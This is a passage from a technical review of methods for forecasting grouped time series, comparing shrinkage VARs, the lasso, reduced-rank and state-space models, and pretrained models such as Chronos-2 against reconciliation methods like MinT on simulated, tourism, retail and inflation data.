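For a single coefficient, this is the same calculation as ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the sum of squared errors. The penalty weight is the error variance divided by the prior variance. A prior that is too tight can override the data, as the last row of the table shows. *Sparse Bayesian vector autoregressions in huge dimensions* (2017) reports the same problem in simulations, where a very tight Minnesota prior kept the coefficients near zero regardless of the data.

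The forecaster can choose λ₁ and λ₂ by testing several values on held-out data. Gruber and Kastner also describe a version that estimates both along with the coefficients. It doesn't require cross-lags to matter less than own lags, so their relative importance can depend on the data.

The original prior also treats the error covariance matrix as known and diagonal. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) points out that this makes large systems much faster to compute but ignores correlation between the equations. For grouped series, the forecaster would still need to estimate that correlation from the residuals to get the uncertainty of the totals right.

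The Minnesota prior suits collections with many weak links and no obvious pattern. Apart from the adjustment for scale, it shrinks the coefficients for neighbouring and distant regions equally. If a few links are strong and the rest are zero, a single λ₂ either shrinks the strong links too much or leaves the estimates of the others too noisy.

### Lasso and related penalties

The lasso is designed for a few strong links. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

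sum of squared errors + penalty × sum of the absolute coefficients.

When the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, the lasso moves every least-squares estimate towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.10, estimates of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.20, 0 and 0. A ridge penalty that halved the estimates would give 0.15, 0.05 and 0.025, which keeps the weak links and shrinks the strong one more than the lasso does.

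Structured penalties apply the same idea to sets of coefficients. The group lasso can keep or drop together all the lags of one series in another's equation, so with ten series it selects among 90 links between series instead of 90 coefficients at every lag. Other versions allow a third lag only if the first and second are in the equation, which suits effects that fade over time.

A sparse model makes sense if most visitors enter the country through one or two gateway regions and then travel on, but less so if every region responds a little to the whole economy. Correlated predictors can also make the selection unstable. Neighbouring regions often have similar histories, so the lasso may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily, then reverse the choice when a few more months of data arrive. The forecasts may hardly change, but the selected links are a poor guide to how visitors move.

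Gruber and Kastner compared sparse and dense approaches in simulations and on quarterly data for the US economy. In the simulations, sparse priors, which favour a few large coefficients, came closest to the true coefficients when most of them were zero, and Minnesota priors did best when none of them were zero. On the US data, sparse priors with separate amounts of shrinkage for own lags and cross-lags gave the best one-quarter-ahead forecasts overall, but no prior was best for every variable and period.

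Other authors favour Minnesota priors. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) concludes that newer sparse priors do not seem to forecast better than refined Minnesota priors, and *Large Hybrid Time-Varying Parameter VARs* (2022) reaches the same conclusion. Both rely on the same comparison by Cross, Hou and Poon, so they are not independent evidence. All these results come from macroeconomic data such as output, prices and interest rates, where fewer series may be close substitutes for one another than in a collection of neighbouring regions.

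### Common factors and reduced rank

A third approach assumes that the regions affect one another only through a few combinations of their past values. In a reduced-rank VAR(1), the coefficient matrix is

Φ = A B′,

where A and B each have k rows and r columns. The product B′y(t−1) gives r indices of last month's values, and A contains each region's response to them. For 77 regions and one index, this takes 153 free coefficients instead of 5,929.

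This restriction is usually too strict for the whole matrix because it also limits the own-lag coefficients. If each region depends only on its own past, Φ is diagonal and has full rank unless an own-lag coefficient is zero. It is better to estimate each region's own-lag coefficient freely and use the indices only for the cross-lags.

In grouped data, the total can serve as the index. An equation with a constant, the region's own lag and the total's lag has three coefficients, however many regions there are. By the earlier approximation for estimation error, with 96 months of data, the total's lag is worth including if it reduces the error variance by at least about 1%. This equation works well if the regions follow one common factor, such as consumer confidence.

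It fails if the effects cancel in the total, as in the earlier three-region example, where the south gains the visitors that the west loses.

A common alternative is principal components, the combinations of series that account for most of the variance. In this example, the first component is the difference between the south and the west, whose past also predicts nothing. The second component is the north, whose past is the useful index. Reduced-rank regression could find this index directly because it chooses indices by how well they predict the next month rather than how much they vary in the same month.

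### Links only within groups

The forecaster can also keep only the cross-lags between series in the same group and set the rest to zero in advance. The data already come with possible groups, such as regions in the same state or products in the same category.

Suppose a state contains 11 of the 77 Australian regions. A one-lag equation for one of them would have 12 coefficients if it included only the regions in that state, compared with 78 if it included all the regions. With 96 months of data, the links within the state would have to reduce the error variance by about 9% for the equation to beat a single-series autoregression. If the equation included only the regions in the same zone, the required reduction would be about 2%, since each of the 27 zones has about three regions.

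Administrative borders may not match the routes that visitors take. Two towns on either side of a state border may have more effect on each other than either has on its state capital. One remedy is to include the past of the rest of the country as a single series, which adds one coefficient per equation. Another is to define groups by distance or travel routes. *Bayesian Generalized Network Autoregressive Model with Structured Shrinkage and Persistence Priors* (2026) does this with a network. A series can depend on its immediate neighbours, on their neighbours and so on, and a Minnesota-type prior shrinks the coefficients more at longer lags and for more distant neighbours.

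A forecaster can remove cross-lags between groups without assuming that the groups' shocks are independent. The error covariance matrix should still cover all the groups, or the prediction intervals for the national total will be too narrow.

### When to estimate the equations together

If every equation has the same predictors, as in an unrestricted VAR, estimating the equations jointly gives the same coefficients as fitting each one by least squares, however strongly the errors are correlated. Joint estimation can improve the coefficients only if the predictors differ between equations, for example because the forecaster has removed some cross-lags.

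Suppose the forecaster knows that the north's past does not help predict the south, and leaves it out of the southern equation. The shared shocks then provide a check on the northern equation:

1. The forecaster fits both equations with both lags. By chance, the north's lag gets a coefficient of 0.1 in the southern equation, although the true value is zero.
2. That error comes from southern shocks that happened to follow the north's past. Since northern shocks move by 18/36 = 0.5 on average for each unit of southern shock, the same accident has probably raised the north's own coefficient by 0.05.
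3. Joint estimation subtracts this 0.05.

The correction reduces the sampling variance of the north's own coefficient by the squared correlation between the shocks, which here is 18²/(72 × 36) = 12.5%. It reduces the variance of the southern coefficient in the same equation by only about 3%. It does not make the southern equation's estimates more precise, because all of that equation's predictors also appear in the northern one. With a shock correlation of 0.8, the reduction for the north's own coefficient would be 64%.

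These calculations assume that the forecaster knows the error covariance matrix. Estimating it for many series from a short record can eliminate the gain from joint estimation. Joint estimation also changes the results when penalties or priors shrink the equations differently, because this has an effect similar to giving the equations different predictors.

### The joint bottom-up method

Bertani and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a four-step method. It models all the bottom-level series with a Bayesian VAR, selects the lags for each series separately and estimates a full error covariance matrix.

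*Screening the lags.* After standardising the data, the method ranks the candidate lags for each series by the approximate probability that each lag belongs in the equation if no other lag does. It then keeps the highest-ranked lags, up to a number the user chooses. For Australian tourism, Bertani and colleagues kept either 12 or 24 of the 3,696 candidates in each equation. They prove that the ranking is equivalent to sure independence screening, a standard method that ranks predictors by the size of their correlation with the target. The screening can process more than a million candidates in seconds.

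The screening is fast because it looks at one lag at a time, but this is also its main weakness. In the two-region country, last month's southern figure has a correlation of 0.40 with this month's northern figure, and last month's northern figure has the same correlation with this month's southern figure. The screening would rate the two links equally, although only the first improves forecasts. Shared seasonal patterns can also fill the list with near-duplicate lags, and the screening can miss a lag that is useful only in combination with others. The number of lags to keep is therefore worth testing.

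A spike-and-slab prior shrinks the remaining coefficients. It is a mixture of two distributions centred on zero. The wide one, the slab, allows large coefficients. The narrow one, the spike, has 5% of the slab's variance by default, so it shrinks unhelpful coefficients strongly without setting them exactly to zero. The model estimates from the data how many coefficients belong to each.

The model estimates the covariance matrix of the shocks together with the coefficients. Because the screening gives each equation different lags, using the correlations between shocks can improve the estimates of the coefficients as well as the uncertainty estimates for the totals. A prior keeps the matrix invertible, and the user can choose a version of it that shrinks the correlations more strongly towards zero. Bertani and colleagues warn that assuming uncorrelated shocks may cause some of the shared shocks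 to be estimated as lagged links.

The method draws many possible futures for all the bottom-level series at once, then sums each draw to get every total, so the forecasts need no reconciliation. The draws reflect uncertainty about the coefficients and covariances as well as future shocks. In the paper's tests on tourism and retail data, the method usually produced more accurate probability forecasts than reconciliation did.

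The cost is computing time. The method estimates the model by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws each set of unknowns given the current values of the others. Bertani and colleagues used 700 rounds on a 2021 laptop:

| Bottom-level series | Lags kept per series | Time per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 12 | 2.26 seconds | 26 minutes |
| 308 | 12 | 36.8 seconds | 7.2 hours |

Roughly doubling the number of series made the method 16 times slower. If that rate continued, 616 series would take nearly five days. Repeated testing multiplies the running time. Bertani and colleagues evaluated their tourism forecasts on 157 rolling windows. At 7.2 hours each, running these one after another on the laptop would take about 47 days.

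For larger collections, they suggest splitting the bottom-level series into blocks, treating the blocks as independent and running the method on each in parallel. This saves time but ignores shocks that affect several blocks, so the forecast of the national total may again look too certain.

The user can also add outside information, such as expert forecasts, as extra predictors. The prior shrinks their coefficients in the same way as those on the lags.

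### A state-space alternative

Pennings and van Dalen (2017), in *Integrated hierarchical forecasting*, also model the series jointly, but without cross-lags. They use a state-space model, which separates the observed figures from underlying levels that the forecaster cannot see. Pennings (2016), in *Advancements in Demand Forecasting*, the thesis that contains an earlier version of this work, gives the details. In simplified form, the model is

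- observed series = S × (underlying levels + seasonal effects) + noise
- each level = trend + γ × its own previous level + shock.

Each product has its own γ. The products share a seasonal pattern, scaled up or down for each one, and the shocks to their levels can be correlated. The Kalman filter estimates all the levels together. Multiplying the predicted levels and seasonal effects by S gives coherent forecasts throughout the hierarchy.

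Correlated shocks can improve point forecasts here, unlike in the earlier example of regions that depend only on their own pasts, because noise now obscures each product's underlying level. If one product's sales jump, the forecaster doesn't know whether its level has changed. A simultaneous jump in a related product makes a real change more likely, so the filter raises its estimates of both levels.

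The gain from a joint model is modest unless there are many related series. Suppose each series is a random walk observed with noise, the random walk's shocks and the noise both have variance 1, and the shocks have a correlation of 0.8 between series. Separate models have a one-step MSFE of 2.62 for each series. A joint model lowers this to 2.54 with two series, a gain of 3%, and to 2.39 with 20 series, a gain of 9%.

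Pennings applied the model to 106 products from a large consumer goods manufacturer, in five groups of 12 to 37. The model has n²/2 + 13n/2 + 6 unknowns for n products, which is 931 for the largest group. Most of them are covariances between the shocks. The training data covered two years of weekly sales, and the third year served as the test. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error:

| Product group | State-space model | Least-squares reconciliation | Better of bottom-up and top-down |
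|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise pots | 39.5% | 48.1% | 61.0% |
| Mayonnaise bottles | 38.2% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Ice cream jars | 34.9% | 42.0% | 46.9% |
| Ice cream cones | 41.2% | 91.1% | 83.4% |
| Shampoo | 29.1% | 38.6% | 49.6% |

Top-down forecasting divides a forecast of the total among the products. The improvement is large in every group, but the test does not show how much of it comes from the correlated shocks. The state-space model also had a shared seasonal pattern, which helps when each product has only two years of history. The comparison did not include MinT.

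Pennings's simulations are less convincing. In one setting, the products are independent and their levels follow random walks. Exponential smoothing of each product is then optimal, so bottom-up forecasts should match the joint model, with an average product-level error of about 27. But the reported errors are 26.6 for the joint model and 55.4 for the better of bottom-up and top-down. Something other than the lack of joint modelling must therefore have made the simple methods perform much worse than they could have.

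Another problem is that the model for the manufacturer's data gives every series, including the totals, independent noise with the same variance. This avoids a singular covariance matrix, but the noise in an exact total must equal the sum of the noise in its parts. The filter therefore treats the total as an independent measurement, although it adds no information to the product figures.

*Does it add up?* (Blagov and Krause, 2026) also builds the sums that link the series into a joint model. It combines a Bayesian VAR with reconciliation in a state-space model that accepts data of different frequencies, such as monthly and quarterly series.

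### Pretrained multivariate models

A pretrained forecasting model has learned from millions of other series, so a forecaster can apply it to a new collection without estimating any coefficients. Most such models forecast each series only from its own past. *Falcon-X* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *Zero-shot Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Using Tabular Prior Fitted Networks* (Jayawardhana, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) both point this out and propose multivariate alternatives.

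The most detailed evidence on whether other series improve a forecast comes from Chronos-2, a 120-million-parameter model from Amazon. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model alternates between layers that combine information over time within a series and layers that combine information across the series in a group. Putting each series in its own group turns off the second kind of layer, so joint and separate forecasts from the same model can be compared directly.

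Chronos-2 learned how series relate to each other mainly from artificial data. Ansari and colleagues generated some of it from randomly chosen VARs, and some by mixing series within the same period, including by adding them up. The training data therefore contained many examples of both lagged dependence and exact sums. This training serves a similar purpose to a prior, since the model does not have to learn k² coefficients from one short record.

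On fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, the cross-series layers raised the average improvement over a seasonal naive forecast by 4.1 percentage points. Related series account for only part of that gain, because many of the tasks also supply outside predictors such as promotions and holidays. The layers also helped on two benchmarks of mainly single-series tasks, especially the one with short histories, where patterns from other series can make up for a lack of data.

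Ansari and colleagues ran a test closer to the problem of grouped series, forecasting 110 components of the German consumer price index for 2021–2025. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing when it forecast each component separately. Forecasting the components jointly within broader categories, such as food, made it significantly more accurate, and it then beat both methods on most forecasts at 3 and 12 months. However, the differences between methods were small. The significance test compared individual component-and-period pairs, which are not independent because the components are related and the periods overlap, so the very low p-values exaggerate the certainty. The comparison did not include a VAR.

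Ansari and colleagues also gave the model all the series in two Australian tourism collections, including the totals. This is possible because Chronos-2 does not need to invert an error covariance matrix. They measured the average relative gap between the direct forecast of an aggregate and the sum of its bottom-level forecasts:

| Collection | Separate forecasts | Joint forecasts |
|---|---|---|
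| Quarterly, 89 series | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Monthly, 555 series | 15.2% | 4.4% |

The joint forecasts came much closer to adding up, although the model had no information about which series were sums of others. This does not by itself make the forecasts more accurate, and the remaining discrepancies in the sums still need reconciliation. After bottom-up summing, the joint version had lower median errors than ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a neural network designed for hierarchies. Ansari and colleagues did not compare it with MinT or a VAR on these data.

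## What published comparisons have found

Published comparisons mostly agree with the theory. Joint models forecast better when some series clearly lead others and the record is long enough to estimate all the coefficients. Without shrinkage, they often forecast worse than simpler models when there are more than a few series. However, few studies test a VAR and MinT on the same data. The strongest results for joint models come from tests of probability forecasts rather than point forecasts.

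### Simulations in which one series leads the others

Bertani and colleagues simulated four bottom-level series, which add up in pairs and then to a total:

- b₁(t) = 0.4 b₁(t−1) + 0.4 b₁(t−4) + e₁(t)
- b₂(t) = 0.4 b₂(t−1) + 0.4 b₁(t−4) + e₂(t)
- b₃(t) = 0.4 b₃(t−1) + 0.4 b₁(t−4) + e₃(t)
- b₄(t) = 0.4 b₃(t−1) + 0.4 b₁(t−4) + e₄(t)

The shocks had variances between 0.6 and 1.4 and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. Each method was fitted to 100 observations from each of 10,000 simulated data sets and used to forecast up to eight steps ahead. The joint models used four lags of all four series, so each equation had 16 predictors. The other methods were bottom-up, MinT with shrinkage, and a copula method, all starting from four-lag autoregressions for the individual series. The copula method keeps MinT's point forecasts but builds the probability forecast by simulating each bottom-level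 series separately, then reordering the simulated values so that the series rise and fall together as they did in the past.

The measure of accuracy was the energy score, which evaluates a joint probability forecast for several series. It is the average distance between the simulated forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated forecasts, and lower is better. The score grows in proportion to the size of the errors, while MSFE grows with their squares, so a 10% lower score corresponds to an MSFE about 19% lower if all errors shrink equally.

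Bertani and colleagues' joint bottom-up method, a VAR with shrinkage, had the best score at every level. The plain VAR came second, and a version of the joint method that treats the shocks as independent came third. MinT and the copula method scored much worse, as did bottom-up. The ranking was the same at all horizons.

This design favours models with cross-lags, because three of the four series depend on the past of the first. If every shock has a variance of 1, forecasts from each series' own past have one-step error variances of about 1.00, 1.19, 1.19 and 1.38. A forecaster who knows the process and all four histories gets 1.00 for each, which lowers the sum by 16%. By the earlier break-even formula, a plain VAR with 17 coefficients per equation then needs about 60 observations to beat autoregressions with five coefficients, and it had 100. If the links between series had removed 5% of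 the error variance instead of 16%, the VAR would have needed about 220 observations and would probably have lost.

The four-period lead also helps the joint models at longer horizons. When they forecast the second series four steps ahead, the value of the first series that will affect it is already in the data.

In a supplement, Bertani and colleagues repeated the test with uncorrelated shocks and with a third series that depends only on its own past. In that version, the autoregressions are correct for half of the bottom-level series. The joint method still had the best scores, and its lead was still largest at the upper levels.

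MinT and the copula method beat bottom-up even at the bottom level. Bertani and colleagues infer that reconciliation captures some of the dependence between the series through their sums, though they could not tell how much or which kind. According to the earlier theory, ideal MinT can improve bottom-level point forecasts only if some series depend on past values of others. But the energy score also improves when a forecast correctly models the correlation between errors, which bottom-up leaves out, so some of the improvement may come from modelling that correlation.

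### Reconciliation and the correlation between shocks

Wickramasuriya also simulated four bottom-level series that add up in pairs, varying the correlation between the shocks within each pair from −0.8 to 0.8. The data came from a one-lag VAR with strong links within each pair. A rise in one series raises the other, which in turn lowers the first, producing fading cycles of about six periods in one pair and twelve in the other. The base forecasts came from automatically chosen single-series models, and the comparison did not include a VAR.

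With 500 observations, the percentage gain from every reconciliation method shrank as the correlation rose, partly because the shocks, which no method can predict, added more error to the sum of each pair. The shocks in each pair have variances of 2 and 3, so their sum has a variance of 1.1 when the correlation is −0.8 and 8.9 when it is 0.8. When this variance is large, even a substantial improvement in the predictable part is a small percentage of the total error.

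Series for regions or products in the same economy are usually positively correlated, so gains in simulations with negative correlations are a poor guide to how much reconciliation will improve their forecasts.

A larger simulation had 36 bottom-level series in six groups of six, or 43 series including the group totals and the grand total. The table shows the change in one-step MSFE relative to the base forecasts, over all series and 1,000 simulated data sets. Unrestricted reconciliation drops the condition G S = I and regresses each bottom-level series on all 43 base forecasts.

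| Method | No negative correlations: 100 obs. | 300 obs. | 500 obs. | Mixed correlations: 100 obs. | 300 obs. | 500 obs. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −4.6% | −3.0% | −7.4% | −17.4% | −16.2% | −16.2% |
| Least squares | −4.3% | −3.7% | −3.7% | −6.4% | −6.2% | −5.8% |
| Variance scaling | −14.0% | −13.0% | −15.5% | −28.8% | −27.3% | −27.7% |
| MinT with shrinkage | −17.3% | −19.3% | −23.0% | −35.0% | −36.0% | −37.7% |
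| Full MinT | −15.1% | −19.5% | −23.5% | −34.3% | −36.4% | −37.9% |
| Unrestricted | +9.2% | −25.3% | −31.0% | −36.7% | −58.0% | −61.0% |

MinT did well even with 100 observations, and shrinkage made little difference. Unrestricted reconciliation was much better with a long record, but with 100 observations and no negative correlations it was worse than no reconciliation. The method appeared to lower the error by 87.5% on the data used to fit it.

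Estimation error explains nearly all of this pattern. The earlier formula for regressions with normal predictors shows how much error estimating 43 coefficients per series adds. Starting from the results for 500 observations, the formula implies changes of +13% and −36% for 100 observations, close to the actual +9% and −37%. For 300 observations, it implies −26% and −58%, and the actual changes were −25% and −58%.

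The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how a VAR would have done. The true process is a one-lag VAR, so with known coefficients it would forecast at least as well as any combination of the base forecasts. It also needs only 37 coefficients per equation. These are upper limits on its MSFE, as a share of the base forecasts' MSFE:

| Case | Plain VAR, at most | MinT with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| No negative correlations, 100 observations | 1.00 | 0.83 |
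| No negative correlations, 300 observations | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mixed correlations, 100 observations | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Mixed correlations, 300 observations | 0.41 | 0.64 |

The plain VAR would probably have beaten MinT in three of the four cases. In the fourth, with 100 observations and no negative correlations, the limit is too loose to show which would be better. The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows one lag is enough, and that the links are as strong as in this simulation.

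### Australian tourism

Bertani and colleagues provide the most direct test on real data, using their 308 monthly tourism series, the most detailed of six levels. They fitted each method to 157 rolling windows of 96 months and forecast up to 12 months ahead from each.

The plain VAR and the joint bottom-up method both used 12 or 24 screened lags per series, but the plain VAR had no shrinkage. The reported results for the reconciliation methods and bottom-up use a 12-lag autoregression, which was the best on average of the three kinds of base model tried.

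The following table shows how much lower the energy score of the joint method with 24 predictors was:

| Compared with | Improvement from the joint method |
|---|---|
| Plain VAR with 12 screened predictors | typically about 10% |
| Joint method with independent shocks, 24 predictors | typically about 10% |
| Reconciliation methods and bottom-up | at least 6% at every level, and at least 10% averaged over levels |
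| Bottom-up alone | at least 17% at every level |

The joint method's lead over the plain VAR was about the same as its average lead over the copula method, the best reconciliation method. The plain VAR, which has cross-lags but no shrinkage, therefore did roughly as well as the copula method. Bertani and colleagues found an advantage over reconciliation only when they combined cross-lags with shrinkage and correlated shocks.

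Shrinkage also made it possible to use more predictors. Going from 12 to 24 made the plain VAR slightly worse. In the joint method, the same increase slightly worsened forecasts at the bottom level but improved them at every other level. Bertani and colleagues suggest that a few predictors are enough for noisy individual series, but that using so few omits some of the lagged dependence that matters for the totals.

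Some of the gap between the joint method and MinT may come from how the study built the probability forecasts. According to Bertani and colleagues, the MinT version used the covariance matrix of one-step errors, although the forecasts ran up to 12 months ahead. If the errors grow with the horizon, MinT's distributions were too narrow. The copula method used the same point forecasts as MinT and scored better, so the construction of the distribution mattered. It probably does not explain the whole gap, because Bertani and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for point forecasts.

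Wickramasuriya tested reconciliation on much smaller collections from the same tourism survey. One splits the national total by four purposes of travel and the other by seven states and territories. The study removed the seasonal pattern, fitted single-series models to at least 120 months and made 144 forecasts one month ahead. The changes in MSFE over all series, relative to the base forecasts, were:

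| Method | By purpose, 5 series | By state, 8 series |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −6.0% | −2.0% |
| Least squares | −0.5% | −0.4% |
| Variance scaling | −3.1% | −1.9% |
| MinT with shrinkage | −3.0% | −0.9% |
| Full MinT | −2.4% | +2.5% |
| Unrestricted | −6.4% | +5.9% |

Bottom-up was the best or nearly the best method in both collections, although it uses no information about how the series relate. Wickramasuriya suggests that the series for each purpose and state have clear enough patterns to forecast well on their own. Another possible reason is that shared shocks link these series more than lagged effects do. In that case, ideal MinT is the same as bottom-up, and estimating its weights only adds error. Most error correlations between the states were positive and weak to moderate, which fits this explanation but does not rule out lagged links as well.

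This only seems to conflict with Bertani and colleagues' finding that bottom-up was the worst method. They scored probability forecasts, and their bottom-up method treated the series as independent, which harms the distributions for the totals much more than the point forecasts.

### Walmart sales

Bertani and colleagues' second data set contains only 65 months of sales for 149 hobby products at ten Walmart stores. They forecast up to six months ahead in 12 windows. Each window had 48 months, but the first 12 supplied lags, which left 36 for estimation.

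In this test, each product's monthly figures were summed into two-month, quarterly and half-yearly figures, and the forecasts for a product had to agree across these intervals. Figures were not summed across products, so the reconciliation methods, which did not include MinT, could not pass information from one product to another. The test shows whether a joint model of many products is workable with a short record, but it doesn't show how such a model compares with reconciliation across products.

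The plain VAR's estimates diverged even after screening had cut each equation to a few predictors. The joint method remained stable and had the best energy score for monthly, two-month and quarterly sales. Two reconciliation methods were slightly better for half-yearly sales, but that comparison uses only 12 overlapping outcomes, one per window. Averaged over the four intervals, the joint method was at least 2% better than each of the best reconciliation methods shown, a much smaller lead than in the tourism data.

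Treating the shocks as independent hurt the forecasts far more here than in the tourism data. The full joint method improved on that version by 26%. The average absolute correlation between products was 0.36, compared with about 0.10 between the tourism series, and 30% of product pairs had an absolute correlation above 0.5. These results fit the paper's warning that shared shocks can show up as lagged links in a model that leaves out correlated shocks. This is more likely with a short record, because chance patterns are harder to tell from real lags.

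The reconciliation methods were more competitive on point forecasts, but their accuracy depended heavily on the base model. This test therefore gives a planner who needs only expected sales in each period little reason to prefer the joint model.

The case for it is stronger if the planner manages many products together. Bertani and colleagues considered a retailer that wants to limit how many products run out at the same time. If each of the 149 products has a 2% chance of running out in a month, about three will run out on average. If demand is independent across products, more than seven will run out in only about 1% of months. If demand rises for many products together, the average is still about three, but months with more than seven are more common, and the retailer needs more stock to avoid them.

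The limits ranged from 45 products down to one, with target confidence levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. Every method exceeded the limits more often than planned. The joint method came reasonably close to the targets in all cases, while most of the others failed completely when the limit was only a few products. This is expected because the other methods reconciled each product separately and did not model how products run out together.

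### Forecasting one total with a few of its components

Other studies test whether components help to forecast an economic total such as inflation. These studies do not include reconciliation, and most measure accuracy only for the total, but they show how a VAR estimated on a record of realistic length performs as components are added.

Lütkepohl simulated five independent first-order autoregressive components and a total that gave the first about twice the weight of the others. The weights varied slightly over time, so a VAR could contain all five components along with the total. He compared an autoregression for the total with VARs containing the total and one to five components.

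He used three sets of coefficients. If the weights are treated as constant, the most that the components' histories could lower the one-step MSFE works out as follows:

| Coefficients of the five components | Largest possible fall in MSFE | Lütkepohl's result with 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0% | Every added component made the forecast worse |
| 0.95, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | about 10% | Components helped with one lag, and two were best; with four lags, using more than one was worse than using none |
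| 0.9, −0.9, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | about 37% | Components helped even with four lags and all five in the model |

Estimation error explains these results. With one lag, a VAR of the total and all five components has seven coefficients per equation, compared with two for the autoregression. Over 100 observations, the extra coefficients add about 5% to the MSFE, which is less than the possible gain of 10% in the middle case. With four lags, the VAR has 25 coefficients per equation, compared with five, and the addition is about 19%, which is more than that gain. A possible gain of 37% is large enough to leave the VAR more accurate at either lag length.

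With 250 observations, the losses were much smaller when the components were identical. Six steps ahead, using components brought little gain in any of the three cases. Choosing the number of lags with an information criterion avoided much of the damage from long lags, but it also reduced the gain when the components differed most.

#### Unemployment in the euro area

Lütkepohl forecast monthly unemployment in the euro area from 2005 to 2008, starting with ten years of data. He used the Akaike criterion to choose the number of lags, up to six. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to that of an autoregression for the total. A factor is a weighted combination of the rates in ten countries.

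| Series in the VAR | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, Germany | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Total, Germany, France, Spain | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Total, Germany, France, Spain, Italy | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Total, one factor | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Total, two factors | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.33 |

Data from a few large countries improved the forecasts considerably, especially 12 months ahead. The advantage may have lasted that long because unemployment rates can drift for years instead of returning to a fixed average.

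Lütkepohl attributes the decline in accuracy with more series to the extra coefficients. But adding Italy raised the one-month MSFE by 35%, which seems too much for the extra coefficients to explain. Even with six lags, Italy adds only six coefficients to each equation, which should raise the MSFE by about 7% by the earlier formula. The forecasts cover only 48 months, so the particular test period may have strongly affected the ranking.

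#### Inflation in the euro area

Lütkepohl forecast inflation using VARs with components by country and by type of product. Several of them lowered the one-month error by 5–8% relative to an autoregression chosen by the Schwarz criterion. But an autoregression that kept only its statistically significant lags also lowered the error by 8%, without any components. The best VAR with country components did no better than this, and all the VARs with product components did worse. The apparent gain from the components may therefore come from a poor choice of lags in the benchmark.

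Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, used five components of euro-area prices: processed food, unprocessed food, industrial goods, energy and services. Their data began in 1992, and they made forecasts from 36 starting months between 1998 and 2000. The table shows the root mean squared error of year-on-year inflation in percentage points:

| Forecast of the total | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months |
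|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression for the total | 0.137 | 0.431 | 0.740 |
| Autoregression for each component, summed | 0.139 | 0.478 | 0.880 |
| Constant growth for each component, summed | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.771 |
| VAR on the components with two lags, summed | 0.151 | 0.670 | 1.402 |
| VAR on the total and components with one lag | 0.143 | 0.451 | 0.800 |
| VAR on the total and components, automatic choice of lags | 0.134 | 0.465 | 0.832 |

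The methods have similar errors one month ahead, partly because 11 of the 12 monthly changes that make up the annual rate are already known. Twelve months ahead, all 12 changes have to be forecast, and the autoregression for the total was the most accurate method. The two-lag VAR on the components had nearly twice its error.

The VAR also did much worse than a forecast that assumed each component would grow at its average rate. This suggests that the lags in this sample contained little useful information, and that the errors in the estimated coefficients built up over the year. Hendry and Hubrich also point to unexpected shocks, a cause Hubrich had identified in earlier work. These shocks pushed several components in the same direction during the test period, so the component errors did not cancel in the sum.

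Only one VAR beat the autoregression at the one-month horizon, by 0.003 percentage points. Hendry and Hubrich did not test the differences for statistical significance because such tests are unreliable with so few forecasts. When they extended the data to 2004, almost no model with component information beat the autoregression.

#### Inflation in the United States

The American results depend on when the sample starts. Hendry and Hubrich used four components of consumer prices and tested the forecasts from 1998 to 2004. With data starting in 1990, component information helped one month ahead but not at longer horizons. With data starting in 1980, it also helped 12 months ahead, and every model with a factor or a single component beat the autoregression.

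Hendry and Hubrich explain that the 1980s contained more variation to learn from. One common factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the components' annual inflation rates over the longer sample, compared with 57% over the shorter sample.

However, adding the older data made all the 12-month forecasts less accurate, including those from the autoregression that the components improved on. The most accurate 12-month forecasts came from the autoregression without the components, fitted to the shorter sample, which excluded the 1980s.

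#### A larger model with shrinkage

These inflation studies used small VARs without shrinkage. In *The transmission of shocks across sectors and the dynamics of sectoral prices* (ECB working paper, 2026), Monti and Van Keirsbilck instead fit a large Bayesian VAR to producer prices in many US sectors. Their prior uses data on which sectors buy from which to structure the long-run relationships between prices. The model's forecasts of headline inflation were about as accurate as those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and more accurate than those of a VAR with a standard Minnesota prior. This supports using known links between series to guide shrinkage, though it does not show whether reconciled sector forecasts would have done as well.

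### Why the results conflict

According to a 2011 ECB working paper, studies of whether to forecast a total directly or through its components often leave their results unexplained. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how strongly the series depend on one another's past values, how good the competing forecasts are, how accuracy is measured and how stable the data are.

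The simulations that favour joint models have strong, permanent lagged links. In Bertani and colleagues' design, these links remove 16% of the bottom-level error variance. A forecaster with real data does not know in advance whether the links are that strong, and must also choose the lags.

A method's measured gain can be several times larger against one competitor than against another. In the tourism test, the joint method's average score was at least 10% better than that of each competitor in the main comparison. The average improvement was 32% against all combinations of reconciliation method and base model, including poor ones. A study that used a weak base model for comparison could therefore overstate the benefit of joint modelling.

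Relationships between series can also change. In the euro-area data, the correlation between monthly changes in total prices and in services prices was 0.71 up to January 1998, and 0.49 when the sample was extended to the end of 2001. The components' weights changed too, and unprocessed food lost almost 9% of its weight in a single year. Hendry and Hubrich argue that such changes favour a simple autoregression for the total, because it has fewer coefficients that can become outdated.

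Hendry and Hubrich later qualified this explanation. Their 2011 paper, *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, shows that a shift in the coefficients at the time of the forecast affects the methods' accuracy but not their relative accuracy, which depends on model misspecification and estimation error.

Direct comparisons between a VAR with shrinkage and MinT appear to be scarce. The studies above include the following methods:

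| Study | Plain VAR | VAR with shrinkage | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|
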